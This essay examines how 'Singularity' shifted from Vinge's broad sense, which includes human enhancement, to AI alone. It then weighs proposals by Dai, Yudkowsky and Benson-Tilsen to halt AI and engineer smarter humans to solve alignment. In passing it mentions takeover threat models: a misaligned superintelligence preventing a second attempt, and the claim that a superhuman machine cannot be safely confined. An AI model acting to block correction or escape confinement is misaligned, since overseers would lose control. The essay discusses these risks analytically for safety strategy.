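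An enhanced person would have everything on Braga and Logan's list. They quote a Wikipedia passage in which Vinge names human biological enhancement and brain-computer interfaces as possible causes of the Singularity, but they don't discuss either as an alternative. They also believe that networked computers will increase human intelligence by helping people share their insights, which is a modest version of Vinge's network route. Prompted by a reviewer, they include one sentence acknowledging that other forms of singularity are "altogether possible" but are not their subject. This acknowledgment is accurate, and it makes their conclusion much narrower than their opening claim.

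Their case against AI also looks weaker than it did in 2017. They argue that logic can only restate what people already know, and that breakthroughs need an imagination that computers lack. This is hard to reconcile with the mathematical proofs of 2026, unless one says that a proof of a famous conjecture adds nothing to knowledge. They suggest exposing a machine by asking whether it has ever been in love or what its happiest moment was. Today's chatbots can answer either question fluently, even if they feel nothing.

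Glenn Zorpette narrows the subject in the same way in *Waiting for the Rapture*, his introduction to IEEE Spectrum's special issue. He describes a movement with many competing hypotheses and scenarios, then writes that the idea of a conscious machine is "central to them all." But the same issue ends with Vinge's *Signs of the singularity* (2008), whose biomedical scenario doesn't require a conscious machine and involves computers only indirectly.

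Other contributors did not share Zorpette's view of what was central. Horgan thought that most versions of the Singularity involved "bionic brain boosting", beginning with cyborgs and ending with uploads. Esther Dyson, a technology investor, said that the singularity that interested her would come from biology rather than machines. The neurobiologist Steven Rose, who was about as sceptical of machine minds as anyone in the issue, rudely dismissed claims that uploading was imminent and suspected that the brain computes far more than enthusiasts suppose. But he also thought that drugs, neural implants and perhaps genetic engineering could do a lot to improve the brain's performance.

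The roboticist Rodney Brooks blurred the distinction in a different way. He said Kurzweil and his colleagues believed that a super-AGI would come either from advances in AI or from "more biological means", among them genetic engineering and brain-computer interfaces. That makes a genetically enhanced person a kind of AGI. Elsewhere in the issue, Nordmann's *Singular Simplicity* (2008) argues against following exponential growth to its logical conclusion. This is a fair objection to any forecast based on a growth curve, but it has little bearing on whether machines or enhanced people could be superhuman.

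In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad is more exact about what he rejects. He notes that people understand the hypothesis in various ways and specifies a version in which artificial agents gain the ability to improve their own general intelligence. Their intelligence then grows at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, which causes a fundamental break in human history. For the sake of argument, Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level, but he thinks the assumptions about growth are mistaken.

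The assumptions are strong. Thorstad calculates that intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold if it grew by 2% a year, and 20 years if it doubled every two years. In Bostrom's model, it increases a thousandfold in under 18 months and approaches infinity soon afterwards. As a warning about such curves, Thorstad cites human population, which grew so fast in the twentieth century that a well-known model published in 1960 predicted it would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection he cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

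Like population, another of Thorstad's examples has nothing to do with machines. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. If drug research has become that much less productive, a drug that makes people far more intelligent may be very hard to find. Thorstad's evidence therefore also counts against rapid human enhancement, though he draws his conclusion only about artificial agents. Vinge's definition requires only that someone create a mind more intelligent than any human, and Thorstad does not argue that this will never happen. He nevertheless credits Vinge's 1993 essay with helping to bring the version of the hypothesis he disputes to the public.

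### Proponents who forgot the other routes

When Vinge wrote in 1993 that "we might never see a Singularity" if Penrose or Searle was right, he overlooked his own biological route to one, as some of his critics have.

He seems to have been thinking of computer hardware, which he expected to level off in that case. He later noted that biology depends on hardware "in an indirect way", which is a partial defence. But he still describes a future with very powerful hardware, which biologists could use to analyse genomes whether or not it could think.

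Vinge also conceded more to Searle than he needed to, because a computer that designed better chips without understanding them would keep the hardware trend going just as well as one that understood them.

By 2008 Vinge had a better answer, which he gave in reply to Brooks's suggestion that computation might be the wrong way to think about what brains do. Vinge said this could be a "showstopper" if people were badly wrong about the nature of thought, but that the research that might lead to a Singularity covers much more than formal computation. He could have said the same about Searle's and Penrose's arguments in 1993.

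Philosophers and editors sympathetic to the idea of a singularity narrowed it too. Eden and colleagues cited Vinge's essay only for the AI scenario. In 2010 Chalmers described the core sense of "singularity" in terms of machines that create more intelligent machines. In his later reply to critics, he wrote instead of "intelligent systems", which can include enhanced people, but he did not remark on the change.

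Summaries of Vinge's work narrowed the idea further. *What is the Singularity?*, on a website devoted to Kurzweil's writings, introduces the 1993 essay as an argument about "superhuman artificial intelligence". Vinge wrote "superhuman intelligence" in his own abstract, and adding "artificial" excludes most of his routes to it. One index's abstract for his 2008 article describes machines as intelligent as humans or more so, and doesn't mention enhanced people. In Brand's summary of a 2007 talk, AIs drive the change, but Vinge wrote in his own summary, which the blog Centauri Dreams printed, that people might "create (or become)" creatures that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative respect.

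### Is it fair to answer only the AI version?

Critics can fairly reply that they answered the argument their opponents made, and that they have no duty to invent a better one and refute it too. The best-known forecasts, by Good, Vinge and Kurzweil, relied mainly on machines. Nobody has argued for a rapid biological intelligence explosion in comparable detail, and Pearce, who came closest, expected inherited enhancement to be slow.

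A successful argument against machine minds would also remove much of what makes the Singularity alarming. Without AI or emulation, engineers would have no minds they could copy overnight or run a million times faster than a brain. Biological enhancement would probably take generations, and it might stop at people only slightly more intelligent than Newton. Anyone who still predicted a Singularity through biological enhancement alone would need new evidence.

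A critic can't fairly claim more than the argument supports. Showing that no computer will ever be more intelligent than a human would not show that technology will never produce a mind more intelligent than any unenhanced human. The second claim requires an argument about genes, drugs, surgery and networks, and none of Searle, Penrose or Dreyfus supplies one.

Braga and Logan's argument does not support the conclusion that nobody needs to think about what much more intelligent people would do to society, though a reader they convinced that the Singularity is science fiction might draw it. Their argument might even support the opposite conclusion, because if human qualities are essential to intelligence, improving human beings becomes the most promising way to get more of it.

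### How people use the word now

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published an essay called *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, and he imagined that the resulting burst of research might produce fast brain-computer interfaces, among other things. Altman thus treats such interfaces as a consequence of the Singularity, while Vinge lists them as a way to reach it.

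Researchers who study the process directly often use narrower terms than "Singularity". METR's reports from November 2026 are about the acceleration of AI research and development, and in the debate that Patel published that month, Erdil gave a date for full automation. These terms make clear what is supposed to happen and to what, while "Singularity" no longer reliably does. They don't cover enhanced people, which is appropriate because the research is about AI.

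Encyclopedias preserve more of the older meaning. In 2014, Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* still described the first superhuman intelligence as arising "through the amplification of human intelligence or artificial intelligence", but its account of what followed turned to machines designing better machines or rewriting their own source code. At another time, the article had a section headed "Non-AI singularity" about radical change without superintelligence. That heading treated AI and superintelligence as the same thing, since a superintelligent enhanced human would not have belonged in the section. One website's copy of the article from March 2026 is filed under the name "AI singularity", but the text still describes Vinge's 1983 prediction as being about "intelligences greater than their own".

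A few essays and encyclopedia entries are too small a sample to establish how most people use the word, but they suggest that "Singularity" now usually means an event brought about by AI, at least when used without a qualifier. There are good reasons for this shift. AI is the route that has advanced, and people have little occasion to talk about a biological Singularity when embryo clinics offer a predicted gain of only seven IQ points.

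Words do change their meaning in this way. In 1930 a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living, and today it is correct to use the word for a machine. If enough people use "Singularity" for the arrival of superhuman AI, then that is one of its meanings, whatever Vinge intended. But a new meaning doesn't change what older writers claimed. Someone who says in 2026 that there will be no Singularity because machines can't think may be using the word correctly, and the argument may even be sound, but it would not refute Vinge, who meant something different by the word.

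## Does the distinction change what should be done about AI?

Someone who hopes that superhuman minds will cure ageing, but fears that superhuman AI would kill everyone, faces a hard choice if "Singularity" means the arrival of such AI. Vinge's definition makes the choice easier because it treats AI as only one means to greater intelligence, so that person can want greater intelligence and still reject AI as the way to get it.

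In 2011 a commenter on LessWrong, a rationality and AI forum, asked why anyone wanted a singularity. If people wanted to cure old age, end scarcity and settle space, the commenter wrote, a group of enhanced humans with IQs of about 250 might manage it without AGI. IQ tests can't measure scores nearly that high, but the suggestion doesn't depend on the number. Another participant doubted that anyone could count on steady progress in so many fields.

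Stopping AI would not by itself stop a Singularity. If every government closed its AI laboratories, embryo clinics would still be open, so a government that wanted no superhuman minds of any kind would have to regulate both. Vinge thought that nobody could prevent the Singularity but that people might influence how it began. He compared this to starting an avalanche and admitted that the right push might not be obvious. Some people who work on AI safety now think the right push is to halt AI and make people more intelligent first.

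### The case for enhancing people first

The LessWrong commenter was replying to Wei Dai's *Some thoughts on singularity strategies* (2011). Dai had argued since 2004 against MIRI's plan to build a "Friendly" AI, a superintelligence that reliably acts in humanity's interest. Researchers now use the term "alignment" for the problem of making AI do this.

Dai reasoned that building a superintelligence takes some minimum level of intelligence, and that people seem "just barely smart enough" to build an unsafe one. It would be surprising if the same level were enough to build a safe one. If it isn't, researchers who try now will probably fail and may build an unsafe AI by accident. Dai therefore suggested using cloning or embryo selection to produce many people of von Neumann's ability, with IQs of 180 or more, and trying to delay all significant AI work until they were adults. He called this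 intelligence amplification, using the term more broadly than Vinge did in 1993.

One commenter objected that people build things with knowledge as well as intelligence, and that knowledge accumulates. The same species invented both windmills and space shuttles. Dai answered that he was thinking of roughly the next hundred years. On that timescale, there is little difference between a problem people can never solve and one that would take them five centuries.

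The idea now has better-known supporters. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares call for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence, which they expect to kill everyone. The book's companion website recommends several ways forward after a halt, and its page *Why would making humans smarter help?* describes enhancement as the most promising. Another page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, says that alignment is probably solvable but looks far beyond what today's researchers could get right on the first critical try. The first try matters because a superintelligence with the wrong goals might prevent a second.

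Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has set out the argument in the most detail. He spent seven years at MIRI and then co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to work on engineering the genes of future children, according to *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (Doom Debates, 2025). His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets the goal of creating many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach naturally. He chose this level because he thinks safe AI depends on solving philosophical problems that nobody alive can solve in the few decades available.

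The plan has four premises:

1. Today's researchers will probably not learn how to make superhuman AI safe in time.
2. Governments can halt its development until enhanced people are ready to work on the problem.
3. Enhanced people would solve the problem sooner than they would build an unsafe AI.
4. Enhanced people would not themselves be as dangerous as the AI.

Dai's geniuses would be within the human range, so in his plan enhancement is a step toward a Singularity that would come through AI or later improvements to human minds. Benson-Tilsen's target is an IQ of about 205, just above the rough marker of 200 for superhuman intelligence. If his plan worked, a Singularity in Vinge's sense might begin before anyone built the safe AI.

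### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky once argued against waiting for enhanced people. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he wrote that he had considered both intelligence enhancement and AI at the start of his career and chosen AI. His main reason was that he did not expect enhancement beyond the human range to arrive in time to make much difference to the development of self-improving AI. He did not say that enhancement was impossible, and he said he had no strong confidence that Friendly AI was easier or safer.

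Yudkowsky's fullest argument that AI would be easier to build than enhanced human minds concerned brain emulation. He argued that a computer able to simulate a brain neuron by neuron would need far more power than the brain itself uses. Neuroscientists would have had detailed pictures of working brain circuits for years before anyone ran the simulation, and they would need to understand those circuits very well to improve the simulated mind without driving it mad. Someone with that computing power and knowledge could more easily build an AI. Yudkowsky compared the alternative to enlarging a bird until it was the size of a Boeing 747. As for enhancing living people, he feared that regulators would not approve the experiments and pointed out that even geniuses need years to learn their field.

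Yudkowsky concluded that it would be a mistake to neglect Friendly AI in the hope that enhanced people would do it better. Waiting could be fatal if AI turned out to be easier than enhancement, while working on Friendly AI would do no harm even if AI turned out to be much harder.

In the 2011 thread, Dai pointed out that this reasoning omits a possible case in which unsafe AI is about as hard as enhancement and safe AI is much harder. Work on safe AI would then do harm by drawing resources away from enhancement and making unsafe AI more likely to come first. Yudkowsky now believes that alignment is beyond today's researchers, which is close to the case Dai described.

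He also changed his mind about stopping AI. In 2008 he wrote that halting an unwanted technology usually requires everyone's agreement, which he considered impossible. In 2016 he told Horgan that he couldn't see how any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long, since computers were already everywhere. He said that if he ruled the world, he would set up a well-paid research project on an island, where people could work on AGI without publishing results that brought the danger closer. By 2025 he and Soares wanted development to stop.

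His judgement about timing has changed less. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the book's website, calls the attempt to keep up with AI "doomed" but says that humanity should enhance people anyway, because the enhanced people might find a way out. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought AI would probably come first, so he concluded that researchers should not wait for enhancement, but he now thinks that AI has to wait.

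### Would smarter people build safe AI first?

A commenter on Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) objects to the plan to enhance researchers, arguing that more geniuses would speed up all intellectual progress, so the world would end up in the same place, only sooner. Suppose that at today's pace of research, unsafe AI is 20 years away and safe AI is 40. If enhanced researchers double the speed of everything, unsafe AI arrives in 10 years and safe AI in 20.

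In this example, enhancement makes safe AI arrive first only if it speeds up safety research more than twice as much as other AI research. If it doubled the speed of other AI research and made safety research five times as fast, safe AI would arrive in 8 years and unsafe AI in 10.

Even this may be too generous to the plan, because building a safe AI takes most of the discoveries that an unsafe one requires, as well as those that make it safe. Benson-Tilsen raises this problem himself in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay on how human intelligence amplification (HIA), his name for enhancement, might make AI more likely to destroy humanity. If he is right, people who don't care about safety can finish first, however quickly the others work. The third premise then depends on restraint as much as on speed, because people able to build an unsafe AI would have to decide not to, or somebody would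 have to stop them.

*HIA and X-risk part 1* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025) argues that greater intelligence would also help with restraint, because a sufficiently intelligent researcher would see the danger more vividly. Similarly, someone who has understood exponential growth since childhood is alarmed by the first thousand cases of a pandemic, while others aren't alarmed until the hospitals fill. If nearly all the most able people in the world said that AGI was too dangerous to build, less able researchers would also find it harder to tell themselves that the critics didn't understand the technology.

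The same essay argues that good outcomes take more ideas to achieve than bad ones. For example, it is easier to pile up nuclear material until it melts down than to build a reactor that produces steady power. Extra intelligence should therefore help people trying to make AI safe more than those who would make it dangerous. This is plausible, but today's AI companies are also trying to build something that works, which takes many ideas, so extra intelligence should help them too.

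Benson-Tilsen also expects enhancement to weaken the motive for building AGI. If millions of geniuses were already curing cancer, people would have less reason to risk building a machine that might do it. Companies would still have commercial reasons to build one, because a program, unlike a geneticist, can be copied and sold to everyone.

Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument uses Bostrom's reversal test. Making everyone less intelligent would probably not reduce the danger from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence happened to be the safest, so making people more intelligent probably would reduce the danger. He says this isn't really a proof, and *HIA and X-risk part 2* offers the reply that laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a sudden change could weaken society's ability to control dangerous technology. If so, there is a reason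 the present level might be the safest, at least for a while.

The commenter on Dai's 2025 post doubts that intelligence brings caution. The geniuses alive today mostly don't work on AI safety, and the commenter thinks they have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI. A few thousand more geniuses also wouldn't necessarily change who makes the decisions, because millions of people are already more intelligent than the typical head of a government or company without being in charge.

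A participant in the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* makes the similar point that almost none of the millions of people with IQs above 145 are trying to do anything about the danger from AI. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost none of them work on any given problem. It would be more useful to know whether, among people who understand AI well, the most intelligent are the most worried. Neither of the commenters has figures on that, nor does Benson-Tilsen.

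In 2011 Dai suggested that the risk of accidentally building an unsafe AI rises and then falls as the builders become more intelligent, because people of low ability can't build one and people of very high ability know how to avoid it. If today's researchers are still on the rising side, a small amount of enhancement would increase the risk. Commercial embryo tests offer a predicted gain of only about seven IQ points, so the world would get small gains first. This supports Benson-Tilsen's high target of 205, but a programme with that target would probably produce many people at 130 and 150 along the way.

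Benson-Tilsen lists many other ways his plan could backfire, though he says he doesn't believe all of them. The most serious for the plan is that enhanced people might make the halt harder to enforce. He distinguishes "Red" AI research, which scales up proven ideas in enormous training runs, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas. Enhancement would probably speed up Blue research more, because it lacks difficult ideas. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its electricity use, but they can't easily find a brilliant theorist with an ordinary computer.

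Alignment may also benefit less from new talent than AI research does. AI researchers can run thousands of experiments in parallel and combine whatever works. Benson-Tilsen thinks most of the important problems in alignment appear only in real AGI, so alignment researchers have little to experiment on and often have to learn one hard lesson before they can look for the next. Ten thousand fairly bright people might then speed up AI without helping much with alignment, which would need the few people who are extraordinary.

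### Can enhanced people be trusted?

Vinge did not think amplification was clearly safer than AI, partly because it could create a "sinister elite." He was also not sure that spreading the benefits would solve the problem, because he thought even an internet that woke up along with all humankind could be a nightmare. Software that helped a committee work as a single mind might be excellent for a research team, but in politics it would enforce the power of whoever wrote the rules.

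Vinge's other doubt was about the deadly competitiveness that people inherit. It may be unnecessary today, when losers can often copy the winners' methods and join their enterprises, but an enhanced person would keep it and be much more able to act on it. Vinge did not think anyone could safely confine a superhuman machine. Confining an enhanced person might be just as impractical, and it would also be wrong to lock someone up for being too intelligent.

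In 2008, Yudkowsky similarly worried that pushing a brain further beyond its natural design would increase the risk of insanity, and that an evil enhanced person might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI. An engineer could at least try to design a machine with wide margins of safety, which evolution never gave the human brain.

The website for his 2025 book is more reassuring, saying that enhanced people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else, and that humans come "pre-aligned" in ways that machines do not. But *Why would making humans smarter help?* makes this claim about "modestly smarter" humans. The plan needs people who can solve what the best living researchers cannot, and Benson-Tilsen's people would be more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. Even an ordinary human brain doesn't guarantee good behavior, as tyrants have shown, and the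 comparison with ordinary people becomes less reliable the more enhancement the plan requires.

Benson-Tilsen's answer to the danger of an elite is to let everyone use the technology. A few enhanced people can escape the majority's control, but the majority becomes better at restraining them if it is enhanced too. This is a good reply in the long run, but the first enhanced children would be born before most families could get access. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he warns that this early group might become a close community whose members all made the same mistakes, and that the public might trust them too much. Open access also means that nobody can reserve enhancement for people who would use it well.

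Even well-meaning enhanced people might not choose to work on AI risk. A commenter on Dai's 2011 post pointed out that motivating them to do so is itself an alignment problem. If one in a hundred did, 10,000 enhanced children would supply 100 researchers, and AI companies would presumably offer the same people a lot of money. Parents who pushed their children into the work would be treating them as tools. Critics already find the project sinister, as the title of Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* shows.

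The best reason to trust enhanced people more than AI may be that they develop slowly. Society would have about twenty years to see how the first of them turned out, and none of them could quickly make many copies of themselves.

### How long would AI have to wait?

A child conceived in 2027 would be about 22 in 2050, the age when many people begin research. Even Ege Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040, ten years before that child could start work. Dwarkesh Patel, who expected a longer wait until November 2026, now thinks AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030, when the child would be about two.

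Children conceived in 2027 would also get only the small gains that today's embryo tests offer. A participant in the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimates that a much stronger genetic method might be ready in 5 to 10 years if someone spent $200 million to $1 billion on it. Laboratories would have to learn to make eggs and sperm from stem cells, and then either edit genes repeatedly or select the best chromosomes. The table assumes that this work starts in 2027, that parents use the method as soon as it is ready, and that the children need ten years as researchers to solve alignment.

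| | Today's embryo tests | A much stronger method |
|---|---|---|
| Conception | 2027 | 2032 to 2037 |
| First research | 2050 | 2055 to 2060 |
| Alignment solved | 2060 | 2065 to 2070 |
| Length of halt, from 2027 | 33 years | 38 to 43 years |

The first column is shorter but less believable, because people who gained seven points would probably not solve what today's best researchers can't. A realistic version of the plan therefore needs a halt of about 40 years. Another participant expected researchers to wait until one lightly modified generation had grown up safely before trying anything stronger, and made what was admittedly a wild guess that useful enhancement was about 50 years away.

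The longer a halt has to last, the more likely it is to fail. If it has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 45% chance of lasting 40 years and a 36% chance of lasting 50. The yearly risk might also rise, since computers would probably keep getting cheaper, which would let more people break the ban.

Benson-Tilsen knows that most people think AI will arrive too soon for his plan to engineer the genes of future children, which he calls "reprogenetics". He responds in *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* that AGI could come within ten years but might also take many decades, which would give the children time to grow up even without a halt to AI development. The speed of recent progress makes that longer timeline harder to rely on. In *New cause area* (March 2026), he calls a pause the top priority but writes that "in the long run, you still need an out". He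 estimates that even if AGI is likely within 15 years, having enhanced people in 40 years instead of 50 would reduce the risk by about a percentage point.

His argument also challenges people who want a halt but have no plan for ending it. If alignment is too hard for people as they are, a 40-year halt without enhancement might leave the next generation with the same problem and better computers. More time would help only if unenhanced researchers could eventually solve it, and Dai's critics in 2011 thought they could.

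### Faster methods

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* specifies adult enhancement because there seems to be too little time to raise a generation of researchers. Dai's 2011 post mentions drugs, brain surgery and improving minds after emulating them. In the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one participant suggests brain implants or signalling molecules, which carry messages between cells.

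Adult enhancement could shorten the plan considerably if it worked. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview* gives an optimistic ceiling of 45 IQ points for editing an adult's genes. That would take a researcher with an IQ of 160, which about one person in 30,000 has, to 205, Benson-Tilsen's target for strong enhancement. If the method took ten years to develop and the researchers needed another ten to solve alignment, the halt would have to last 20 years. At a 2% yearly risk of collapse, it would have a 67% chance of lasting that long. But nobody has made a healthy adult even 15 points more intelligent this way, and the 205 figure holds only if the treatment adds as much to an exceptional brain as to an ordinary one.

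Another disadvantage of implants and emulation is that research on them could help people build AI. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* warns that if scientists began to decode how the brain stores information, half-understood results might inspire AI researchers before the biologists could finish. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that anyone able to emulate and improve a brain could probably build an AI more easily, which makes the problem look worse.

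Governments would also have to decide what the halt covers. A ban on all superhuman software would include an improved emulation of a human researcher, unless it exempted minds of human origin. If the purpose is to prevent minds that can be copied overnight and run very fast, that exemption would defeat it. Drugs and gene therapy don't raise this difficulty, so they fit the plan better than implants or emulation, but no existing drug or gene therapy comes close to what the plan requires.
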